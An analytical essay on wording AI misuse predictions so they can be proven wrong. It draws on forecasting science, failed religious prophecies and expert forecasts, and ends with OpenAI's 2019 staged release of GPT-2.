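# Making AI misuse predictions specific enough to be proven wrong

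## What makes a prediction checkable

AI misuse, also called malicious use, is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks, forging a politician's voice, mass-producing propaganda, or getting help with a biological weapon. Specialists have worried about it for decades, and legislators and business leaders have joined them since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that companies have cited the risk of misuse as a reason to restrict access to their models, that policymakers cite it as a reason for regulation, and that it is part of the case for halting the development of more capable systems. It would be useful to know how often such warnings come true, but their wording often makes that impossible to establish.

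An invented but typical prediction might read, "Criminals could use advanced AI to carry out serious cyberattacks in the coming years." If a gang shuts down a hospital's computers eighteen months later, and police learn from a seized laptop that the gang had asked a chatbot to polish its ransom note, the author can cite the attack as confirmation. If eighteen months pass without a notable attack, the author can reply that companies heeded the warning and tightened their safeguards, or that the coming years are not over. Because the prediction fits both outcomes, neither helps a reader judge whether the author understood the danger.

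Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring expert forecasts, said in a class published by the website Edge (2015) that prominent pundits have mastered "appearing to go out on a limb" without doing so. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out its conditions, time frame and likelihood.

### The missing parts

The sentence about criminals has eight gaps that need filling before it can be checked. Each gap lets the author reinterpret the prediction after the outcome is known.

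A checkable prediction first has to name the actor and the act. "Criminals" covers both a bored teenager and a professional ransomware gang, and "cyberattacks" covers almost anything. Goldstein and Sastry give a historical case in which these two details determine whether a prediction was right. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide their own activity, including the trade in child sexual abuse material. An analyst who had predicted only that public encryption would endanger the country could have claimed success, while one who had predicted Soviet break-ins would have been wrong and would have learned something from it.

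The author also has to say what the AI system does. A ransomware gang could use AI to polish its ransom note or to find the security flaw it breaks in through, but only the second use changes what the gang is able to do.

A checkable prediction also needs a baseline, meaning how much of the harm there would be without the AI system. Hospitals suffered ransomware attacks before chatbots existed, so a count of attacks in some future year shows little by itself. For a single task, the equivalent measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they already have. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate it with an exercise from June 2023, in which students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result spread quickly among policymakers and in the press, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot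 with Google or any other tool. Follow-up studies that did measure uplift had more mixed results. The result also depends on which comparison is chosen. An AI system that looks for software flaws might be compared with an existing automated testing program, a single expert with such a program, or a large team with many of them, and it could easily beat one of these and lose to another.

Size and date are simpler to specify. "Serious" needs a number, and "the coming years" needs a last day. Without that day, a forecaster can always say the event will happen eventually, which *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists among the classic defences of a failed prediction. The prediction also needs a probability and a resolution source, the named publication or dataset that will be used to judge whether it came true.

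With all eight in place, the prediction might read: "In 2027, criminal groups will shut down the clinical systems of at least 30 of the country's hospitals for a day or longer, against an average of 20 a year from 2020 to 2022. In at least ten of these cases the health ministry's published incident report will find that the intruders got in with AI-written code. Probability: 70%." This version is clumsier and may be a bad forecast. The past average is a crude estimate of the baseline, since ransomware might have grown without any help from AI, though the clause about AI-written code partly makes up for that. But if the ministry's reports for 2027 list 22 shutdowns, everybody can see that the predicted event did not occur.

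### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, which applies probability to practical choices, has a quick check for whether a question is worded precisely enough. The question passes if a clairvoyant who sees the whole future could answer it without asking what you meant. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) calls this the clairvoyance test. Its example is "the price of wheat in 1980", which fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, of what kind, on which date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. According to the manual, the quantity passes once the wording specifies 10,000 bushels, the Chicago Commodity Exchange and the closing price on June 30, 1980.

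The manual came from the Decision Analysis Group, a consulting group led by James Matheson at the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International). Its main academic member was Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who coined the term "decision analysis", according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026). Howard had used an imaginary clairvoyant for a related purpose, to ask how much a decision maker should pay for perfect information. The group wrote the earliest version of its manual for a private client in 1973, and *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) described its method of interviewing experts in a journal. In his later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. This matters a good deal for AI misuse, because the clairvoyant can count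 hospitals but cannot tell you whether an attack was "serious", "sophisticated" or "significant".

The hospital sentence above is not quite checkable either. If one company runs five hospitals on a shared network and the network goes down, it is unclear whether that counts as one shutdown or five. Most first drafts have an ambiguity like this, and resolution criteria can remove it. These are written rules, fixed in advance, for which outcomes count as yes and which as no.

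Staël von Holstein and Matheson also required that the quantity being forecast lie outside the decision-maker's control. This is awkward for an AI company forecasting misuse of its own model, because the company also chooses the safeguards and the release date. A year with little misuse could mean that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. When a quantity depends on something else, the manual advises splitting the question and assigning a probability to each case. For a model, this gives two conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event given that another has occurred. One is for misuse if the company releases the model openly, and the other is for misuse if it keeps the model behind safeguards. Only one of these conditions will occur, so only that forecast can be tested.

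A prediction can be checked only against published evidence, because that is all the resolver, the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the outcome, has to work with. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions about late 2025. An expert forecaster hired for the study settled a random sample of 100 by hand. Three had no valid answer because the data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the admissible sources did not publish the required figure for the other two. The automated resolver caught only one of the three. Human question writers do no better. Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Misuse is a harder subject than most of these,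 because the people who know the most about an attack have reasons to keep quiet.

Precise wording also has a drawback. Readers normally care more about the larger question behind a precise one, and they may answer that question instead. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalled a question about whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The teams did find traces, which could have got there in several ways. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting contests about global catastrophes, lists this trade-off between rigor and relevance first among its challenges. Nobody has a general solution, but a forecaster can ask several narrow questions around a broad one and acknowledge that together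 they cover only part of it.

### How a probability can be wrong

A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the hospital forecast gives a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can correctly reply that this left a 30% chance of it not happening. To test forecasts between 0% and 100%, we have to score each one and look at the scores together.

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues define as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

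The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and announces q. The expected score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The announcement affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% to get attention should expect a worse score, 0.33 instead of 0.24. Without scoring, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. In the discussion at Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that an analyst who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody consults. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that somebody who believes 95% may do best to say 100%.

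A forecasting score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149. About 29% of those questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who knew only that and answered 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21.

Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about eight of every ten events they give an 80% chance happen. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that it rains on 70% of the occasions when weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, but that the foreign policy experts Tetlock followed were generally overconfident. The 29% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell likelier events from less likely ones, so calibration alone is a modest achievement.

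Bosse and colleagues warn that telling a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one requires outcomes on many questions. If the true chance is 70%, saying 60% worsens the expected score by 0.01 per question, but the gap between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per question. The expected gap therefore reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. No company has published anything like 340 checkable predictions about misuse. Gross overconfidence shows up much sooner. If a forecaster gives 90% to each of five unrelated events and none of them happens, sound forecasts would produce that result only once in 100,000 times.

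Predictions about messy subjects can be checked too. Between 2011 and 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on more than 200 questions, from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and scored every entrant by Brier score. Tetlock's team won, and grouped its top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters", a term now used for people with a measured record of unusual accuracy. They stayed more accurate than the others from one year to the next, which luck would not explain.

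### Words in place of numbers

Most warnings about misuse use words like "could", "may" or "likely" instead of a probability. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. If the event then happens, the Brier score can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.01, depending on which probability was meant.

American intelligence analysts ran into this problem early. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, describes how Sherman Kent, who helped run the Office of National Estimates, took "serious possibility" in an estimate about an attack to mean around 65%. When he asked members of the Office's board what they had understood by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

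One response is a probability yardstick, a fixed table that gives each word a range of percentages. US intelligence agencies have one, in which "likely" means 55–80%, and British government assessments use another. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether the American table gets its meaning across. They showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind, then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. (An answer of 1–15% for "very unlikely", officially 5–20%, shares 10 of the 19 points that the two ranges span, an overlap of 53%.)

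Readers who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32% with the intended range. A link to the table raised this to only 39%. Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it, and those who did reached only 44%. Printing the numbers in brackets right after the word raised the overlap to 66%. Negative words did worse than positive ones, and "unlikely" did worst. These were mostly Australian volunteers, and professional readers may do better, but putting the number next to the word takes little effort and is still the practical lesson. Even with a printed range, the score depends on which number within it the writer meant. A "likely" event that fails to happen scores 0.30 if the writer meant 55% and 0.64 if the writer meant 80%.

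### Plausibility, performance and observed use

A prediction can be fully specified and still be supported by the wrong kind of evidence. Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, then at OpenAI, sort evidence about misuse into stages, each answering a different question about a system X and a harmful use Y.

Plausibility concerns whether X can do Y even once. The typical method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get the harmful result. It is fast, and a company can do it before release. A negative result is less reliable, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

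Performance is how well X does Y, including how reliably, at what cost, and with what uplift over the alternatives. Researchers measure it with benchmarks and experiments. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters written by either people or a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that faked constituent mail would work, but not that anyone was sending it.

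Observed use means that people do Y with X in the real world. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their own users, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking about application, actor and frequency. In their example, testers fear that terrorists will have a chatbot design a new chemical weapon, then find that the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an ordinary attack. Misuse has occurred, but the prediction about the weapon is still unconfirmed.

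People who argue about misuse often treat evidence about one stage as evidence about another. A red-team transcript of a model writing working malware is evidence that the model can do it, but leaves open whether criminals who already have malware will bother to use the model. Evidence of use is weak evidence of uplift, because a gang caught using a chatbot might have done just as well without it. An absence of known cases is even weaker evidence, because covert misuse often goes undetected, the cases that surface may differ systematically from those that don't, and a newer system may tempt people who ignored the old one. An author who predicts use therefore has to decide beforehand whose records will count and how to interpret a lack of recorded cases.

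## What people do when their predictions fail

Even when a prediction includes a date, a number and a named source, its author can decide after it fails that it meant something else. Social scientists have studied this kind of reinterpretation most closely in religious groups that predicted a catastrophe on a particular day and then saw the day pass without one. The comparison is only about reasoning and doesn't imply that AI researchers resemble sects. The religious cases are useful because the predicted events would have been so obvious that nobody could claim they had happened.

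### Dorothy Martin's flood

In the most famous case, Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials wrote messages through her hand. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health center, and his wife Lillian. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

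Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes a night when Martin repeatedly sent people into her backyard to meet saucers that did not come. Early on the 21st she produced a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned away most reporters now contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the aliens were only late. The three psychologists had expected something like this. They argued that a person who has given up a great deal for a belief feels a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance when the facts contradict it. Dropping the belief would mean the sacrifices were for nothing, so the person explains the failure away and looks for converts, whose agreement makes the belief easier to hold.

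Festinger and his coauthors expected a failed prediction to leave believers more convinced only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) list in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, a study of another group. Believers must hold the prediction with deep conviction, must have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo, and must have fellow believers to support them. The prediction must also be specific enough to fail clearly, and the evidence that it failed must be undeniable. The last two conditions nearly define a checkable prediction. If Festinger and his coauthors were right, making a prediction precise does not stop people from reinterpreting it, and a clear failure can strengthen their belief.

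*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time, and concludes that its central claims are false. The group was recruiting well before the flood date. Martin's messages from April and May 1954 already told her to spread the news. In August, Charles Laughead sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to the book, none of them published it, but it appeared in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, and a second letter followed in October. On December 18, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity "has led to a great deal of proselytizing". In early December, a salesman of cemetery lots received more than an hour of instruction at the house, and on December 18 an Air Force sergeant received an hour and a half. The book places the salesman's visit in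 a period of minimal recruiting but uses the sergeant's to illustrate how vigorous the recruiting had become.

The group faded quickly after the date and dissolved. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian*, another UFO magazine, that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and her students compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prediction or the message that called it off. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. He also found none that they promoted the prediction again, although they kept writing and speaking to audiences who might have welcomed it.

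The researchers also helped produce the events they described. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead explained why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin began writing the message about the light. One paid observer had entered the group with an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took it as independent confirmation. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news article about Kelly's study, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

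Several people think Kelly goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas, who specializes in UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting is narrow, and that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Kelly's paper answers this by noting that Festinger and his coauthors compared the group with the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, and counted only the belief in that return as refuted, not Christianity as a whole. By the same standard, Martin's general belief in aliens is irrelevant.

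The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the wider theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a Psychology Today column. They point out that it never predicted that conviction always grows after a failure, or that the growth lasts, and that it rests on thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who read an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God, and believed the article was genuine, then expressed stronger belief in his divinity. The theory also predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will move further toward its position if they had a choice about writing it. In a large 2024 replication, people moved toward the essay's position, but those given a choice moved no further than the others. The Harmon-Joneses attribute this to the experiment's design.

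A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* thought Kelly had shown that the researchers interfered, but not that they knew their central claims were false. That is a fair point about motive, but the notes on early recruiting were the researchers' own, so they had the facts.

On both accounts, the people who had made the prediction reinterpreted it, and for anyone interested in predictions, this narrower point is more useful than the question these critics are arguing about. The message about the light lasted only a few days, and Riecken helped shape it. But later, without his help, Martin claimed that she had never expected a physical pickup, and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly rightly reads these remarks as backing down, but they also change what the prediction had meant. His evidence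 counts against the stronger claim that a clear failure strengthens belief and sets off recruiting.

Other researchers who looked for that effect mostly failed to find it. Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden followed a Pentecostal group, about 135 of whose members spent 42 days in fallout shelters awaiting nuclear war. The members came out saying their faith was stronger, but made no new effort to recruit. Melton (1985) reports in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that they instead went back to their leader's recorded prophecies and found that none had predicted an imminent attack.

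### Whether groups survive

Melton, who studies American religion, concluded from such cases that, within religious groups, "prophecy seldom fails". Outsiders look at the one prediction that went wrong, while members see it as part of a much larger set of beliefs and friendships, which they have good reason to keep. Members usually keep them through what Melton calls spiritualization, deciding that the event did happen, but somewhere invisible.

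Melton's main example is the Millerites. William Miller calculated that the world would end in 1843, moved the date twice, and admitted his error after the last date, October 22, 1844, passed. Most of his estimated 50,000 followers did not. Some set new dates, such as 1854, and lost supporters each time one passed. Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in New York State, found a lasting solution. He concluded that the date was correct but the location was wrong. In his view, Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven that day and had more to do there before coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of the group that accepted this explanation. Melton observes that it made the prophecy impossible to prove false.

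The same thing happened more quickly in the Universal Link, a network of groups that expected a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members thought this would be a spectacular event involving atomic energy. Nothing happened, and a year later a leading member in Michigan was describing a great outpouring of spiritual energies, which she compared to a disturbance in the balance of charges in an atom.

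Lorne Dawson's influential 1999 review agreed with Melton that many groups survive a failed prophecy, though Dawson thought Festinger had made too much of recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes that conclusion, partly because of survivorship bias. A group that collapses the week after its prediction fails leaves little for a scholar to study decades later, so the literature overrepresents groups that lasted. Kelly also argues that scholars misread the cases they had. He reports that, of Melton's five examples of survival, two broke up immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and one has an unknown fate. Melton and Dawson both count Martin's group as a survivor, and Dawson also counts a Canadian group that his own source described as defunct. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome in the published case studies is that the group dies.

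Jehovah's Witnesses are the obvious exception, and they have often reinterpreted their predictions. According to the Watchtower online library, which their own organization runs, early members expected to receive their heavenly reward in the spring of 1878. When they didn't, they concluded that believers who had already died had begun to be resurrected to heavenly life at that time. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt found in 1970 that failed predictions nevertheless reduced the Witnesses' recruiting, and a later study found the same among Dutch Witnesses after their disappointed hopes for 1975. Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to the word "failed". In his view, the Witnesses changed their dates mainly because they revised their biblical chronology, and they use prophecy more to see a divine plan in history than to predict events.

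The Witnesses also fit a second finding of Kelly's. Groups that base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that rely on one person's revelations. This is probably because the first kind of group can blame its own arithmetic instead of the authority, while a prophet who speaks for aliens can blame only the revelation. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), a study of ancient oracles and modern prophecy, makes the general point that only a specific expectation can be proven false, never the prophecy from which somebody derived it. Similarly, forecasters who work from a theory can give up a failed forecast and keep the theory.

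### Twenty dates in Montana

The clearest record of how people respond when predictions fail repeatedly comes from Balch and colleagues, who followed a sect in Missoula, Montana, from 1980 to 1996. They attended the sect's meetings, interviewed members and defectors, and spent the night of the first predicted catastrophe in its fallout shelters. The sect had split from the Baha'i faith under a chiropractor named Leland Jensen and probably never had more than 200 members. Between 1980 and 1995 it announced twenty dates for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. Jensen set the first two, and his deputy Neal Chase set the other eighteen with Jensen's approval.

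Jensen first predicted that nuclear war would begin on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity within an hour. He had also written that any religion unable to predict the exact moment lacked divine guidance, which should have made a failure hard to explain away. When the war did not come, he said that the Tribulation described in the Book of Revelation had begun that day on a spiritual level. He said that telephone calls from reporters as far away as Australia fulfilled a verse about an angel pouring a bowl into the air. When Mount St. Helens erupted nineteen days later and covered Missoula in ash, he called it a warning of what was to come.

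Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York City in late November 1992. Three months later, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with ordinary explosives. Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", took a season to mean three months, and announced that he had predicted the attack to the second. In October 1994, after several more misses, he claimed a 100 percent track record. But if an event three months late counts as a hit, each prediction covers three months instead of a day. Eighteen such predictions could cover up to four and a half of the six years from 1990 to 1995, long enough that some disaster in or near New York was fairly likely.

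Balch and colleagues sorted the leaders' explanations into seven types:

- The prediction came true spiritually.
- It came true physically, but in an unexpected way.
- The leaders had miscalculated the date.
- It was only a prediction, based on fallible research, and not a prophecy from God.
- The leaders had a duty to warn people even though the date was uncertain.
- God had granted a reprieve.
- The prediction had been a test of faith.

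Jensen's followers behaved differently from him. After the 1980 failure he urged them to teach more than ever and brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped and attendance fell sharply. Nobody left for six months, and those who then did usually left over some other quarrel. In 1986, when Jensen expected Halley's comet to strike the earth, members hardly prepared. Before the date they were telling one another that God might be testing them again, or that Jensen was only a man. By the 1990s one of his firmest supporters was advising prospective members to ignore Chase's dates, and in 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still placed much emphasis on them.

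Members began using their excuses for past failures as disclaimers on new predictions, and the leaders were the last to do so. From 1993 the leaders hedged in advance, and before one predicted date Chase said he didn't care whether the bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year". Their predictions also shrank, from the end of the world to local disasters. Balch and colleagues explain the hedging as a way of saving face in advance. It makes the predictions less useful to everyone else, because a prediction that already includes all of its author's earlier excuses can no longer turn out wrong.

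### Experts

Academic experts react to failed predictions in much the same way. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected dated forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting on politics and economics. For some events, he also asked how likely the outcome would be if their own view of the situation were correct, and how likely if a rival's view were. Those answers imply how much an expert should change their mind once the outcome is known.

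Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed lowered their confidence less than their own earlier answers required. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident in her view, and says an event has a 90% chance of happening if she is right and a 30% chance if her rival is. If the event does not happen, her confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 36%, because that outcome had a 10% chance on her view and a 70% chance on her rival's. If she reports 70%, she has made less than a quarter of the change her earlier answers require. Tetlock also found that these experts defended themselves with a fairly small set of arguments.

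Some of the experts Tetlock studied defended their failed predictions by arguing that the event nearly happened. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 Quebec referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that the timing was off and that Canada would break up later. A third group argued that the conditions for their forecast were not met, because a government had not followed the policy they assumed it would. Some admitted the error but called it the right mistake, since overestimating the Soviet Union, for example, was safer than underestimating it. Tetlock also lists three other defenses: an outside event intervened that no theory could have covered, politics is too chaotic to forecast, or an unlikely outcome happened to occur.

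Any of these arguments can be true. The vote in Quebec was close, and unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. But experts whose forecasts had failed found the arguments much more persuasive than did experts whose forecasts had come true, which is evidence of bias. Experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong.

In November 2010, 23 economists, investors and commentators published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, which was about to buy $600 billion of government bonds. They wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation" and would not help employment. Over the next four years, inflation on the Fed's preferred measure averaged a little under its 2% target. Unemployment fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, although nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without the purchases.

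When Bloomberg reporters contacted the signers in October 2014, none who replied said the letter had been wrong. The financial writer James Grant said there was plenty of inflation, on Wall Street if not in the shops. The historian Niall Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" and the lack of a date. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that clever forecasters never give a number and a date, and that inflation would rise above 2% at some point.

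Ferguson was right about the wording. The letter gave no probability or deadline, so it can never be proven wrong. US inflation did reach 9.1% in June 2022, after a pandemic and much larger bond purchases, and a signer could now claim that only the timing was off.

### The reinterpretation moves

Comparing the religious cases with the expert ones gives a list of seven moves. The list omits Balch's "test of faith", which has no real counterpart among experts, and Tetlock's remaining defences, which excuse a failure without changing what the prediction meant.

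| Move | What the author claims afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It happened in another form | The event took place, but not where or how people expected | Edson moved Christ's arrival to a sanctuary in heaven; Grant found the inflation on Wall Street |
| The timing was off | The event came on another day or is still coming | Chase added three months to reach the World Trade Center bombing |
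| It nearly happened | A small change would have brought it about | Experts on Canada cited the Quebec referendum |
| The warning worked | The event would have come if people had not acted | Martin's group spread enough light to cancel the flood |
| The conditions were not met | The prediction assumed something that did not occur | Experts said that a government had not followed the policy they assumed |
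| It was the right mistake | Erring in this direction was prudent | Jensen and Chase said that silence would have put blood on their hands |
| It was never a prediction | The words only described a possibility, or readers misunderstood them | The Pentecostal group reread its recorded prophecies; Ferguson pointed to the word "risk" |

The claim that the warning worked deserves more consideration than the others, because people sometimes do act on warnings and prevent the harm. Martin's version is absurd only because light has no known effect on floods. Where the precaution could plausibly have worked, an outsider needs some evidence that people took it and that it made a difference, and the absence of the disaster is not enough. Forecasters also have a motive to make this claim, because it is the only response that turns a failed prediction into an achievement.

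A fair check on any of these moves is whether the author would also accept it when it lowers their credit. If an attack three months late confirms the prediction, the author should have accepted a window three months longer beforehand, along with the lower credit that a wider window earns. If a near miss counts in the author's favor, an event that barely happened should count against them.

### What a date changes

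These cases suggest that a dated, observable prediction is harder to explain away than a vague one, but the evidence is weaker than the number of examples implies. It is clearest for audiences, because dates let other people notice when a prediction failed. The forecasters themselves still made excuses. Jensen and Chase defended every date they set, including one specified to the minute, and Tetlock's experts found excuses for forecasts with explicit deadlines. Members of the sect, however, stopped building shelters and stopped believing the next announcement, while supporters of the 2010 letter never had a date on which they had to consider whether its prediction had failed.

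People who had missed a date also tended to become vaguer. Martin came to say that nobody could know the hour. Many Millerites settled on a return that was near but undated, and Jensen's group began to hedge before the event. We would expect this if setting dates causes forecasters real trouble. It is also a reason to examine how a forecaster words the next prediction, as well as the excuse for the last one.

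The religious evidence comes from small groups that scholars noticed because something odd had happened to them. The Montana sect is a single case, and the researchers who studied it call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Researchers influenced what happened on the night of Martin's predicted flood, and scholars still disagree about how most of the other groups ended. In *Prophecy and Dissonance*, Stone (2009) complains that half a century of research reduced Festinger's thesis to whether believers recruited. As a result, he argues, many studies paid less attention to how believers reinterpreted the prediction, which is the part that matters here. Tetlock's sample is much larger and better documented, but all of his forecasters made predictions with deadlines. None of these studies gave some people a vague prediction and others a dated one about the same event, and compared how the two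 groups explained the result.

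## OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would withhold the full version because people might misuse it. Some people still cite the episode as proof that AI companies exaggerate danger, while others cite it as sensible caution. Both interpretations are possible because the announcement, like the 2010 letter to the Federal Reserve, gave no probability or deadline for the misuse.

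### What OpenAI wrote

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by doing so repeatedly it could continue a passage for a page or more. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical subjects.

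The post then listed four possible misuses of such models. People could write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. OpenAI introduced the list with "We can also imagine" and allowed for other applications it could not yet anticipate.

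The post lacks most of the eight parts of a checkable prediction. It names the acts loosely and makes clear that the model would write the text. But it identifies the people involved only as "malicious actors", some of them political, and does not say how much fake text they would add to what people already wrote, how much harm it would do, by when, or how likely this was. It names no records that would show whether the prediction came true. The only deadline is a promise to discuss the release strategy again in six months. Because the list of misuses is open-ended, any misuse would fit it.

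The post was also more tentative than its reputation suggests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a news article from April 2026, says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", but the post does not contain that phrase. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, pointed out this uncertainty a day later. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) was more confident than OpenAI. He was sure that people would use the technology maliciously, and thought the most likely culprit was a foreign power, which could train its own copy for about $100,000.

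### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It called this a staged release and said it wanted to give people time to study each version before the next one came out. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers.

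In May, OpenAI listed some of the factors it had considered before publishing the 355-million version, including evidence of use "in the wild" and expert-informed inferences about uses that nobody could observe. In August, it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan. This was the closest OpenAI came to a testable condition, but it did not say how much malicious use would be enough or who would judge.

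*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes how the company's researchers monitored misuse. They sorted potential misusers into three tiers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, and looked for signs of activity online. They found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out, and concluded that the threats were "not as immediate" as they had thought.

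When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it offered evidence on each of the three stages that Goldstein and Sastry would later distinguish: plausibility, performance and observed use. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. People surveyed by Cornell University rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish. The company wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

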